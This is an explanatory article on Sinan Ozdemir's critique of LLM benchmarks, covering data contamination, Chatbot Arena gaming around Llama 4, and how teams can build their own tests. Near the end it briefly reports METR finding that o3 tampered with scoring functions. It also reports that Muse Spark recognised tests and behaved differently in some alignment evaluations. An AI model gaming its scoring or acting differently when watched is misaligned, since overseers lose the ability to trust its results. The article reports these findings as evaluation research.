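# Sinan Ozdemir on evaluating large language models and the limits of benchmarks

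## What does Ozdemir think a benchmark is good for?

Sinan Ozdemir is an author, teacher and entrepreneur in San Francisco who trains engineers to build and test applications of large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, which enables it to answer questions and carry out tasks. A company that releases a new LLM usually publishes its scores on several benchmarks, which are standardised, usually public test sets that people use to compare many models. Leaderboards rank the models by score or by users' votes. Ozdemir examines how much someone choosing a model should rely on these scores and rankings.

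The second edition of Ozdemir's *Quick Start Guide to Large Language Models* has a chapter called *Evaluating LLMs*, which he opens by admitting that he has spent most of the book building systems and much less of it testing them. In February 2025, Pearson released his eight-hour video course *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs)*, with one lesson on benchmarks and their pitfalls. He spoke about those pitfalls that May at ODSC East, a data science conference in Boston, and previewed the talk in his newsletter, AI Office Hours. His book *Building Agentic AI*, which also covers evaluation, came out in December 2025. No talk or post of his on evaluation from 2026 has turned up.

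He also has a commercial interest. He advises companies, including the investment firm Tola Capital, and he founded Crucible, which Pearson's listing for a live version of the course describes as a platform that helps teams turn existing workflows into custom models. A seller of custom models benefits if customers believe that general scores reveal little about how a model will do on their own task, though that belief may still be correct.

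### Test sets, agreed and public

Ozdemir's fullest written account is the newsletter post *Beyond Benchmarks*, which starts with how engineers test any model they train. They divide their data into three "splits". Suppose a company has 10,000 customer emails, each labeled with the department that should answer it. Its engineers might train the model on 8,000, use another 1,000 for validation (checking progress and comparing settings), and keep the last 1,000 as a test set for the end. They must not use the test emails before then, or the model could score well by memorizing them. If two teams use the same splits, neither can get a better score just by having better data.

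This arrangement doesn't work for LLMs, because the companies treat their training data as a trade secret and build each model for as many people as possible. Outsiders can still hold only the test constant, so somebody proposes a public test set, others adopt it, and each company may train on anything except the benchmark's questions. This is weaker than the original arrangement because outsiders mostly have to take a company's word that there was no data contamination, meaning that no benchmark questions or close copies of them got into the training data.

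### The start of a conversation

Ozdemir is less critical of benchmarks than the title of his 2025 podcast episode with Jon Krohn, *LLM Benchmarks Are Lying to You (And What to Do Instead)*, suggests. "I'm not against benchmarks," he told Krohn. He called them necessary because without them everyone would be arguing about whose home-made evaluation to believe. He said people use them to follow broad trends in what LLMs can do, to decide which models to consider for a job, and to market products. He mentions marketing as something people do, without recommending it. He thinks a benchmark should start a conversation about a model, not end it, so he recommends using scores only to shortlist models and then testing those models on one's own task before choosing one.

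Ozdemir doesn't blame the people who make benchmarks. He thinks the institutions behind the twenty or thirty best-known ones vet their questions thoroughly. He puts the responsibility on the companies that advertise the scores and the customers who read them.

Ozdemir explains what goes wrong between those two groups with Goodhart's law, a maxim from the 1970s named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A high leaderboard rank helps sell a model, and customers mistake the rank for everyday usefulness. The company therefore has a reason to tune the model for the score, which can rise without much improvement in the ability that the benchmark's makers wanted to measure.

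Ozdemir does not apply Goodhart's law strictly, though. He thinks a narrow benchmark is a good target when the job is equally narrow. His example is a test of choosing the right financial tool, for a model that has to choose financial tools. This exception makes sense if the trouble comes from the difference between the test and the job, because when the two are nearly the same, a company that chases the score has to do most of the useful work.

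This is also why he dislikes the question "Which model is currently the best?", one of the hardest he gets in lectures. Ozdemir would rather people ask how a particular model will do on their own task, and whether any benchmark indicates that. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) similarly suggest replacing "How good is the model?" with the question of whether people can trust a system built on LLMs to behave as intended when conditions change.

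The leading models of late 2026 support his view. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* page ranks that Anthropic model first of 74 on the firm's general intelligence index but last of 73 on cost, at $26.54 per task. It lists the time per task as about 44 minutes, so a bank that wants its chatbot to answer in two seconds can't use the model, whatever its rank. Even on a single test, which model is best can depend on the scoring. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page reports two scores for AA-Briefcase, a test of office work. Fable 5.2 beats the company's own Claude Opus 5.5 by 66.1% to 61.2% under a rubric (written grading criteria), but Opus 5.5 is narrowly ahead, 1800 to 1785, by Elo, a rating based on head-to-head comparisons.

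### Humanity's Last Exam

Ozdemir's main example is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI published in early 2025. They wanted a harder test because leading models were already scoring above 90% on MMLU, an older multiple-choice benchmark across many academic subjects. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report in *Humanity's Last Exam* that nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote questions for a share of a $500,000 prize pool. Each question was first tested on several leading LLMs. Only the questions the models got wrong, about 13,000, went on to human reviewers, who kept 2,500 after two rounds. About a quarter are multiple-choice, and the rest require a short exact answer. In one sample question, the model must say how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

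HLE's makers call it the final academic benchmark of its kind "with broad subject coverage". Ozdemir objects that by "academic" and "broad" they mean "almost entirely STEM". He is largely right. *ReThinker* (2026), a paper on scientific reasoning in LLMs, reports that mathematics makes up 45% of the 2,158 text-only questions, computer science and AI 10%, and biology and medicine another 10%. That is about two thirds without counting physics or chemistry. "Almost entirely" still seems too strong for an exam that includes a question on closed syllables in Biblical Hebrew, and in a caption in the same post Ozdemir writes "mostly" instead. Phan and colleagues deliberately favoured mathematics because they see it as a test of reasoning that carries over to other fields.

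His complaint about trivia is weaker. He found three questions tagged "League of Legends", a video game, and one about the length of a war in the lore of StarCraft, another game. Three questions out of 2,500 can change a score by at most 0.12 percentage points. The makers' rules also explicitly allow trivia if experts accept the answer as unambiguous.

This objection contains a better one, which Ozdemir makes in the podcast. Someone who marks only the final answer can't tell whether a model memorised a fact or identified a gap in its knowledge, searched, and pieced the answer together. Ozdemir finds the second ability much more interesting. Phan and colleagues measured part of it by having each model state its confidence from 0% to 100% and comparing that with how often it was right. The typical gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 73% to 89% depending on the model, so the models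 were mostly wrong while reporting high confidence. Anthropic's table for Fable 5.2 gives accuracy on HLE but omits this figure.

Ozdemir expected a model to pass the exam eventually (he writes "when", not "if"), and he had three questions ready for its maker:

1. Could the model look up information during the exam?
2. Can the maker prove that it didn't fine-tune the model on similar data?
3. Why should a user care whether a model knows StarCraft lore?

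Scores on the exam have risen since Ozdemir discussed it. In the exam's own paper, OpenAI's o1 had the best result on the full set, at 8.0%, and o3-mini scored 13.4% on the text-only questions. Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026 according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), scores 74.2%.

Anthropic labels Fable 5.2's score "with tools", which means the model could look things up, while the o1 figure comes from a test without tools. The table does not make clear how much the tools added for Fable 5.2. For an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, a web page also called *Humanity's Last Exam* summarises Anthropic's technical report and gives scores of 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search and code execution. If the gap is similar for Fable 5.2, search explains only a small part of the climb from 8%. Another part comes from the low starting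 point. Phan and colleagues had removed questions that existing models could answer, and they say the first scores were low partly by design.

The table does not show whether the exam's questions were in a model's training data. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam, used another model to check the transcripts for looked-up answers, and marked the confirmed cases wrong. These precautions catch cheating during the exam, but not exposure to the questions in training. The exam's makers keep a private set of questions for roughly this purpose. A score on that set, from someone other than the company, would come closest to the proof Ozdemir asks for, but the table doesn't include one.

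A published score can't show why a user should care, because that depends on the user's job. Anthropic makes the exam's top scorer, but it recommends that customers start with Opus 5.5, which scores lower at 67.7%, for most everyday coding and office work.

Ozdemir could also have asked which model answered the exam questions. Fable 5.2 has safeguards that pass many biology and cybersecurity queries to Anthropic's Opus models, and the company reports its scores with safeguards on unless it notes otherwise. In an independent test, the earlier Fable 5 refused 9% of the exam's questions and scored 53%, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. Some of the answers behind the 74.2% may therefore have come from an Opus model.

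### The case for the exams

HLE was not built to help companies choose a chatbot, as Ozdemir acknowledges. He suggests that such exams may exist to signal the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people in every area, but says that even a score of 100% would not convince him it had arrived. Phan and colleagues agree that high accuracy would not by itself suggest AGI or the ability to do research independently, so his objection is more to the exam's name and publicity than to its paper.

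Ozdemir's answer still leaves room for the more modest claim that the exam tracks general academic ability over time. Phan and colleagues say scientists and policymakers need a common reference point, and for them a rise from 8% to 74% in under two years is informative, even after correcting for tools and the low starting score. Ozdemir has little reason to object, since following broad trends is the first use he lists for benchmarks.

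Moritz Hardt's defence of benchmarks is more of a challenge. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt accepts the standard criticisms, including Goodhart's law ("All of this is true"), but argues that benchmarks drove progress in machine learning anyway. Wolfe, in *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark*, likewise credits good benchmarks with speeding up AI research as well as measuring it. Hardt's best evidence comes from ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising what is in a photograph. Models that ranked higher on ImageNet also ranked higher on many other image datasets, even though companies had competed over it fiercely for nearly a decade, which by Goodhart's law should have ruined it. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset as unlike ImageNet as they could make it except in size, trained the main models on it from scratch, and got the same ranking. Scores did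 not carry over between datasets, so Hardt concludes that the useful product of a benchmark is the ranking.

If that held for LLMs, the leader on a public benchmark would probably lead on a company's own task too, and much of the testing Ozdemir recommends would be unnecessary. Hardt doubts that it does, because LLMs train on different and unknown parts of the internet, and a worse model may score higher because its training data prepared it better for the test. He would correct for this by fine-tuning every model on the same task data before comparing them. Another problem is that leaderboards that merge many tasks into one ranking behave like voting systems, and adding a weak model can change the order of the models at the top.

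Anthropic's own table allows a rough check. These are the scores, in per cent, of the four models for which it gives a result on HLE, next to three tests of practical work by agents (LLMs that work through a task in steps, choosing and running tools as they go):

| Model | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | Terminal-Bench-Science (research) | AutomationBench (business workflows) |
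|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2 | 69.9 | 74.6 | 51.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.7 | 62.3 | 58.7 | 42.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.6 | 56.3 | 52.6 | 31.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2 | 65.5 | 68.1 | 41.4 |

Fable 5.2 leads the four on every test, much as Hardt's ImageNet results would suggest, but the order of the other three changes from test to test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is last on Humanity's Last Exam and second on both coding and research. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has no exam score in the table, but it beats all four on business workflows, with 53.9%. Four models are a very small sample, and Anthropic chose which tests to show. Still, a buyer who shortlisted the top two models on the exam would have missed the runner-up on coding and the leader on business workflows. Even using benchmarks only to make a shortlist, as Ozdemir does, depends on picking one that resembles the job.

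## Can a company's published score be trusted?

A buyer who finds a benchmark close to the job still has to decide whether to believe the score, which usually comes from the company that sells the model. Ozdemir worries that the model may have seen the questions during training, and that the company may have tested it under conditions that rival models didn't get.

### How questions leak into training data

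Benchmark creators usually publish the answers with the questions so that others can score their own models. AI companies gather much of their training text from the internet, so they will collect the questions and answers unless they filter them out. Removing the original files isn't enough, because people also discuss the questions, translate them and write their own versions. Training data written by other LLMs can also contain benchmark questions. CodeAlpaca is a set of 20,000 programming exercises that an OpenAI model wrote for training other models. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that it contained reworded copies of 21 of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a coding benchmark.

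Companies mostly look for leaks in two ways. The first, n-gram overlap, takes less computation and is close to a keyword search. A program flags any training text that shares a long enough run of words or characters with a benchmark question. OpenAI set the minimum at 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. The second, embedding similarity, compares meanings. A small model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be treated as a direction in space. Texts with similar meanings point in similar directions, so the program flags a pair if the cosine of the angle between them is above a threshold, such as 0.5.

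N-gram overlap checks easily miss reworded test questions. One question in GSM-8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, begins "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day." In the reworded version, the ducks "produce 16 eggs each day", and Janet eats three for her "morning meal" rather than for breakfast. The arithmetic is the same, but the two versions never share more than four words in a row.

Embedding similarity is better at catching reworded questions, because rewording keeps the meaning. Ozdemir writes that the study's questions passed both checks, which is only partly true. Yang and colleagues tested the methods on pairs of questions from three MMLU subjects, half rewordings and half random. They scored each method by F1, which runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means catching every rewording with no false alarms. N-gram overlap scored 0 on every reworded set. With one common model, embedding similarity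 scored 0.81 to 0.99 on English rewordings but at most 0.18 on Chinese translations. A multilingual model caught the translations but scored 0.11 on reworded English questions about US history.

Much of the trouble comes from the threshold, because questions in the same subject resemble each other anyway, and more so in some subjects than in others. At a threshold of 0.8, the program has difficulty detecting reworded sociology questions, while at 0.4 it wrongly flags many abstract algebra questions.

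### The Llama 2 experiment

To find out how much such leaks could matter, Yang and colleagues had a strong LLM reword a benchmark's questions, and reword them again whenever the overlap check still detected the copy. They trained Meta's Llama 2 on the reworded questions and tested it on the originals. The version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) rose from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU and from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM-8K. CodeLlama, a coding version, rose from 36.0% to 81.1% on HumanEval.

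Ozdemir says this Llama 2 "would have beaten GPT-4" on MMLU. OpenAI had reported 86.4% for GPT-4, so Llama 2 finished half a point behind. It beat GPT-4, with 89.9%, only when Yang and colleagues reworded the questions but not the answer options, which disguises the test less. In their abstract, they describe the performance as "on par with GPT-4". Ozdemir may have taken the stronger wording from the blog post by Yang, Chiang and colleagues, *Catch me if you can!*, subtitled *How to beat GPT-4 with a 13B model*. Llama 2 did beat GPT-4 on HumanEval, where GPT-4 scored 67.0%.

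The experiment shows that a hidden leak can greatly inflate a score, but it doesn't measure how much leaks inflate the scores companies publish. For the MMLU test, Llama 2 was trained on the reworded exam 16 times, whereas a commercial model's training data might contain a few reworded questions, each appearing once among trillions of words.

Yang and colleagues also built a better detector. For each benchmark question, it uses embedding similarity to find the few closest training texts, with no minimum similarity required. GPT-4 then checks whether one text in each pair rewords the other. The detector scored at least 0.94 on every MMLU set. It uses ordinary GPT-4 with a suitable prompt, not an LLM fine-tuned for the task as Ozdemir believes, so a team can run the same check on its own training data without training a detector first.

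With it, the researchers found reworded copies of 18.9% of HumanEval's problems in a sample of The Stack, a public collection of code. They found reworded copies of only 0.5% of MMLU's questions in part of FLAN, a general training set. Yang and colleagues note in the blog post that StarCoder's developers had already removed files containing HumanEval's solutions from their data. The sample the researchers checked still contained reworded versions of 15.9% of the problems.

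### Do companies clean their data?

Ozdemir argues that because cheating is so easy and models still aren't acing every benchmark, companies are "likely doing a decent job" of removing leaked questions. This argument counts against the crudest cheating, because a company that had trained Llama 2 repeatedly on MMLU would have got a score near GPT-4's. But a smaller leak might add only a few points, which nobody could distinguish from ordinary progress.

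The recent history of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real programming problems from public code projects, is a good test of his inference. Its best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and by Ozdemir's reasoning such slow progress suggests clean data. Yet OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports contamination in every leading model it tested. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the solutions and had it question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem over 15 turns. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original programmer's fix or exact details of the task description. Gemini could do so when given only a task's ID. Because GPT-5 might have revealed the answers in its questions, OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for hints.

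Scores had also stalled because part of the test was broken. Engineers examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, usually because the hidden tests checked for details that the task description didn't mention. These roughly 82 flawed problems make up about a sixth of the benchmark, so a model that failed all of them could score at most 84%. GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required an `edit_only` setting that the description didn't ask for, and in its reasoning the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced that setting.

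OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommends SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder leaks. Its evidence is fairly credible because it counts against OpenAI's own model and a benchmark the company helped create, although a company has its own reasons for preferring one benchmark to another. The evidence also weakens the case for Ozdemir's confidence in the vetting of well-known benchmarks, since three experts had reviewed each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified.

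### The small print

Ozdemir also worries about the tables on launch pages that compare models' benchmark scores. Under a benchmark's name is often a note such as "five-shot, CoT". Five-shot means that the tester put five worked examples in the prompt before the question. CoT stands for chain of thought, which means the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Ozdemir takes the note as a sign that the company first asked the questions without this help, got a disappointing result, and added help until its model won.

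Five-shot prompting is an ordinary way to run MMLU. Yang and colleagues, who had no model to sell, used it for the original Llama 2, so a company's use of it is not suspicious in itself. The problem arises when a company compares models that were tested differently. In December 2023 Google advertised an MMLU score of 90.0% for Gemini Ultra against 86.4% for GPT-4. Google had sampled 32 chains of thought per question for Gemini, while GPT-4's figure came from five-shot prompting. Google's own technical report shows that GPT-4 led by 86.4% to 83.7% when both models were given five examples.

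Ozdemir wants companies to publish how they got each score, let others repeat the test, and advise customers to prompt the model the same way. The advice to customers matters because a five-shot score, measured with five examples in the prompt, is a poor guide to how well the model will do for someone who gives it no examples.

A company can also change the model after it publishes the score. Ozdemir cites a study in which GPT-4 fell from 84% to 51% on a maths test between March and June 2023, after OpenAI updated it. He concludes that the scores OpenAI reported in March weren't accurate. They may well have been accurate for the March model, but by June customers were using a different one.

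### Llama 4 and Chatbot Arena

Meta's customers had a similar problem as soon as the company released Llama 4 in April 2025. Maverick, one of the two Llama 4 models, quickly took second place on the leaderboard Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025).

Visitors to the arena type their own prompt, read two anonymous answers, and vote for the better one. Ozdemir gets this slightly wrong in the SuperDataScience episode, where he says that visitors don't bring a question and are "just shown answers". He also wonders who compares the answers with the correct ones, but nobody does. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings that take account of how strong each opponent was. His main criticism is still right, because the votes measure which answer people like, and a company can tune a model to be likeable.

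The version of Maverick that placed second in the arena was an experimental one that Meta had tuned for chat, and people who downloaded Maverick got a different version. Heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the arena didn't forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the entry's name. But Meta didn't warn readers that the result might not apply to the public model. Gizmodo reported that the arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised "to optimize for human preference", and that they changed their rules.

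Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* reports a more serious accusation from around the same time. An anonymous writer, who claimed to be resigning over it, alleged that Meta's leaders had suggested mixing benchmark test sets into the model's later training. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice president of generative AI, called the claim that Meta had trained on test sets "simply not true", according to ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores*.

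Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants in the arena in a single month before the launch. The arena let a few companies do this and publish only the results they chose. Such selective publication inflates ratings even if nobody tunes anything, because every rating depends partly on luck. If 27 variants were equally good, the luckiest would on average score about two standard errors above its true level.

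Singh and colleagues also found that companies can train for the arena, even though its prompts keep changing. When they raised the share of arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the arena's data. Most of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes in the arena, and they disclose this. They want the arena to publish every result and to cap the number of private variants, for example at three per company at a time.

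In mid-2025 Ozdemir told Krohn that Meta might be lying or telling the truth about its benchmarks, adding, "Frankly, we'll never know." He also called the claim that Meta used a separate version for the arena a "total allegation" that nobody could prove. He was wrong about that, because the arena's operators had confirmed it in April.

Meta later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions of Llama 4 to raise its scores on particular tasks, according to Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times as he was leaving that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports him saying that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's LLMs after the first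 Llama, so his knowledge may be second-hand.

None of this shows that Meta trained on test questions. A company can pick a different model for each benchmark without training any of them on the test questions, and outsiders can't search Meta's training data because it is private. Ozdemir's "we'll never know" still looks like a reasonable response to that accusation.

### Who owns the answers?

If public questions leak, the obvious remedy is to keep them secret. Krohn proposed keeping a benchmark's answers off the internet, but somebody has to be in charge of them, so Ozdemir asked, "But then who owns it?" Krohn suggested that a university could hold the answers and mark companies' submissions.

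PersonQA, a set of questions about people that Ozdemir mentioned earlier in the conversation, already shows the problem with company-owned benchmarks. It is internal to OpenAI, and Willison (2025) could find no further details of it. Ozdemir says that, according to OpenAI, o3 hallucinates "as much as 40% of the time" on PersonQA and SimpleQA, another test of short factual questions. In its system card, a safety report on the model, OpenAI (2025) gives 33% for PersonQA and 51% for SimpleQA, so his figure matches neither. On PersonQA, o3's hallucination rate was about double the 16% of its predecessor, o1, but its accuracy was also higher, at 59% compared with 47%, because it made more claims overall. Krohn's introduction to the episode also wrongly links the 40% to a question about watermelon seeds, which comes from a different benchmark, TruthfulQA.

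The FrontierMath benchmark is a more troubling case. The research group Epoch AI had mathematicians write several hundred very hard problems and kept most of them private. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved over 25%. Epoch then disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions, with only a verbal agreement not to train on them. The public release of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. The disclosure and the lower score gave people good reason to question OpenAI's result, but they don't prove cheating, because OpenAI may have used more computing power and the two tests covered different sets of problems.

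Ozdemir's question is therefore a good one, but it isn't a reason to reject secret tests. Somebody must own the answers, but it needn't be a company whose model is being tested, and that company needn't have a copy. Yang and colleagues prefer fresh questions, such as those in weekly programming contests, which have to stay secret only until the contest starts. OpenAI is responding to the leaks in SWE-bench Verified by investing in more privately written benchmarks. That should reduce contamination, but outsiders will have to trust whoever keeps the questions.

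### Who checks the scores in 2026?

Some outside testers, such as Artificial Analysis, run the benchmarks themselves. They can give every model the same prompts and settings, so differences in test conditions don't affect the comparison, but they can't see what data a company trained on.

Others get access before a release. OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that assesses dangerous capabilities, 15 days with early versions of o3 and a smaller model. METR found that o3 tried to game the scoring in roughly 1% of its attempts. On one task, speeding up a piece of code, it tampered with the scoring function in 5 of 24 runs. METR scored successful hacks as zero, but a tester who looked only at the final numbers would have recorded them as excellent results.

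Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Kahn reports that Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, found that Meta's Muse Spark did this more often than any other model it had observed. Meta found early evidence that this affected the model's behaviour in a few alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend, but still released the model.

Most recently, on 3 December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the Trump administration to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. The agreement is nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026) and carries no penalties for missing the deadline (Faisal, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, 2026).

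The auditors' job is to "monitor model safety", according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. It is unclear whether this includes checking capability scores. The commitments that the companies signed in September do call for internal controls that monitor what models can do, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. But an auditor could check whether a model can help someone build a weapon without looking at the coding score on its launch page. To verify that score properly, an auditor would have to search the training data for the benchmark's questions, which would require access that outside testers don't normally get.

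## How should a team test a model before deployment?

Customers can test a model on their own work, even though they can't search its training data. Ozdemir first asks new clients, "how do you know your AI is working?" In the SuperDataScience episode, he says they usually answer that they chose the model with the best benchmark score, or that they took OpenAI's newest model, wrote a prompt, and had an intern chat with it a few times before launch.

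Ozdemir has these clients build a test set, which he says will be annoying but should take only a week. The team writes questions for its own task and may ask an LLM to draft more, as long as a person checks every one. Everyone then agrees that a higher score on this set means a better product. The team can then compare models, prompts and fine-tuned versions on an internal leaderboard. Ozdemir wants people to compete for the top spot the way a sales team competes to close deals.

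### Writing the questions

Ozdemir doesn't tell Krohn where the first questions should come from. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, published in January 2026, suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures. A team can find these in its bug tracker, support queue and the checks it already does by hand. Using real failures helps because people who make up questions will mostly cover problems they have already thought of.

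Questions drafted by an LLM can also add less to a test than they seem to. An experiment in *Building Agentic AI* shows this, although Ozdemir ran it for another purpose. He gave an agent a notebook for saving hints while it answered questions about databases. On about 40% of the questions in the BIRD benchmark, the agent's accuracy didn't noticeably improve as it went along. He then took a tenth of the benchmark and had GPT-5 write three rewordings of each question, which made a set of about the same size. On this set, accuracy climbed from 37.7% to 67.2% because hints from one question helped with its rewordings. A team that expands 25 questions to 100 this way still tests only about 25 situations.

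Agreeing on what counts as a correct answer may be harder than writing the questions. In *Evals for AI Engineers*, Shankar and Husain (2026) write that LLM applications have no formal specification of what they should and shouldn't do, and that an answer can be factually right but still inappropriate. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that two experts, working separately, should reach the same pass-or-fail verdict on each task. It also recommends writing a reference solution for each task to prove that the task can be solved and the grading works.

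Even experienced teams build faulty tests. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a published benchmark. An Anthropic researcher found several faults in the test, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because it did not match "96.124991…". With the faults fixed and a less restrictive setup, the same model scored 95%. A company's team can probably build a first version of its own test in a week, but it should expect to spend more time repairing it.

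Ozdemir cites Stripe and eBay as companies that care about their own tests. Stripe built an embedding model to detect fraud, and eBay built one to recommend products. Ozdemir is "willing to bet" that both models would do abysmally on MTEB, a public benchmark for embedding models, and that neither company would mind. This is plausible, since MTEB doesn't test for fraud, but he offers no scores to support it.

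### How much can 100 questions show?

Ozdemir treats the higher score on the internal leaderboard as the better one but doesn't say how much higher it has to be. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, for example, the standard error of its score is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. The standard error measures how far a score typically strays from the true value because of which questions the team happened to pick. If a second model scores 85%, the standard error of the difference is about 5.4 points, which is larger than the difference itself, so the team can't tell from these totals which model is better. It would need about 460 questions for a five-point gap to equal two standard errors, a common rough threshold.

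The team can learn more from the same 100 questions by comparing the two models' answers to each question. If the second model gets five questions right that the first got wrong, and misses none that the first got right, it is probably better. If it gains twenty and loses fifteen, its total is still five higher, but the difference could easily be luck.

Anthropic's 20 to 50 tasks are enough at first because early changes to a product tend to have large effects. For example, an improvement from 40% to 80% on 30 tasks is more than three standard errors. Anthropic says more mature products may need larger and harder tests.

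The leaderboard's top score can also be too high even if nobody cheats. Ozdemir only touches on this problem when he hopes that the leaderboard won't "breed a culture of contamination and cheating". As with Meta's 27 variants in the arena, the best of many attempts is partly lucky. If a team tries twenty equally good prompts with a true accuracy of 80% and independent errors, the top one will score about 87% on 100 questions.

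Ozdemir's remedy is to remove anything too similar to the test from the training data, but this doesn't help a team that is only choosing between prompts. The three data splits in his newsletter suggest a better remedy, which is to use the leaderboard questions as validation data and keep a separate test set for a final check of the winner.

### Asking the same question twenty times

An LLM can give different answers to the same question, so Ozdemir suggests asking each question 10 or 20 times while varying the order of the answer options and the temperature.

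Reordering the options tests for positional bias, a tendency to favour an option because of its position in the prompt. Ozdemir says LLMs tend to prefer the first options, although he thinks the bias is quite small in recent models. In the extreme case, a model that always picks the first of four options would answer correctly every time if the right answer came first, but only about 25% of the time if the team shuffled the options.

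Temperature controls how varied the model's choice of words is. The model gives each possible next word a probability, and at temperature T the software raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales them to add up to 1. If two words have probabilities of 80% and 20%, a temperature of 0.5 makes them 94% and 6%, while a temperature of 2 makes them 67% and 33%. Ozdemir tells his students to try a temperature of 2, the highest value OpenAI's test page allowed, because the model will very probably write gibberish.

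Varying the temperature is the least useful part of Ozdemir's test. Customers will only use the product at the temperature the team has chosen, and a model that fails at a temperature of 2 may be reliable at 0, the setting he used for his own database agent. Most of the repeated runs should use the product's real settings. If a provider doesn't let the team change the temperature, the team can still repeat the questions and reorder the options.

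Ozdemir would pass a model that gets the same answer "more often than not", which is too low a standard for most products. Even a model that is right 90% of the time has only a 43% chance of getting eight independent runs all right (0.9⁸ = 0.43). To have a 90% chance, it would have to be right 98.7% of the time. Anthropic recommends this kind of calculation for products that customers expect to work every time.

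Repeating the test also shows whether a model fails on the same questions each time. Of two models that average 90% on 100 questions, one might always fail the same ten, while the other might fail each question one time in ten. The team can send the first model's ten questions to a person, but it can't predict when the second model will fail.

### Does the order of the tools matter?

Positional bias can also affect agents, because the prompt usually lists the tools they can use. Ozdemir tested this in November 2024 and published the results in AI Office Hours' *Evaluating AI Agent Tool Selection*. He wrote simple tasks that each clearly called for one of five tools. For example, converting 98 degrees Fahrenheit to Celsius using Python called for the Python tool, and adding a row reading "To do" called for the spreadsheet tool. For each task and model, he shuffled the list of tools ten times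 and recorded the positions of the right tool and the tool the model chose. He tested several models from OpenAI and Anthropic, a few of Meta's Llama models, and one each from Mistral and Google.

On average, the models chose the first tool 9.51% more often than it was correct, and chose the later ones too rarely. In Ozdemir's example, if the first tool was correct 95 times, the models chose it about 104 times. OpenAI's models showed the bias too. Claude 3.5 Haiku picked the right tool most often, but Ozdemir warns against concluding that it is the best model for agents, because he tested only his own framework, tools and data.

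The effect is smaller than readers may assume from the 9.51% figure. With five shuffled tools, each comes first about a fifth of the time, so the first tool's share of the choices rises from about 20% to about 22%. AI Office Hours gives neither a margin of error nor the number of tasks, and ten shuffles of one task are weaker evidence than ten different tasks. The models are also two years old. The result is a poor guide to how a current agent will behave, but a team can repeat the test with its own tools at little cost.

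### Should a team grade the steps or the result?

Ozdemir ran the experiment because he thinks a correct final answer can hide a bad process. If an agent tries two wrong tools before the right one, the customer waits longer and the company pays more. He recommends writing roughly 100 questions and recording the first tool the agent should choose for each. He also recommends measuring how many tool calls, how much text and how much time the agent needs.

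Teams benefit from measuring cost and time as well as accuracy. In *Building Agentic AI*, Ozdemir tested his database agent on the same questions as a workflow, a program whose steps he had fixed in advance. Their accuracy was similar, though he graded them by different methods. The workflow was much cheaper and faster.

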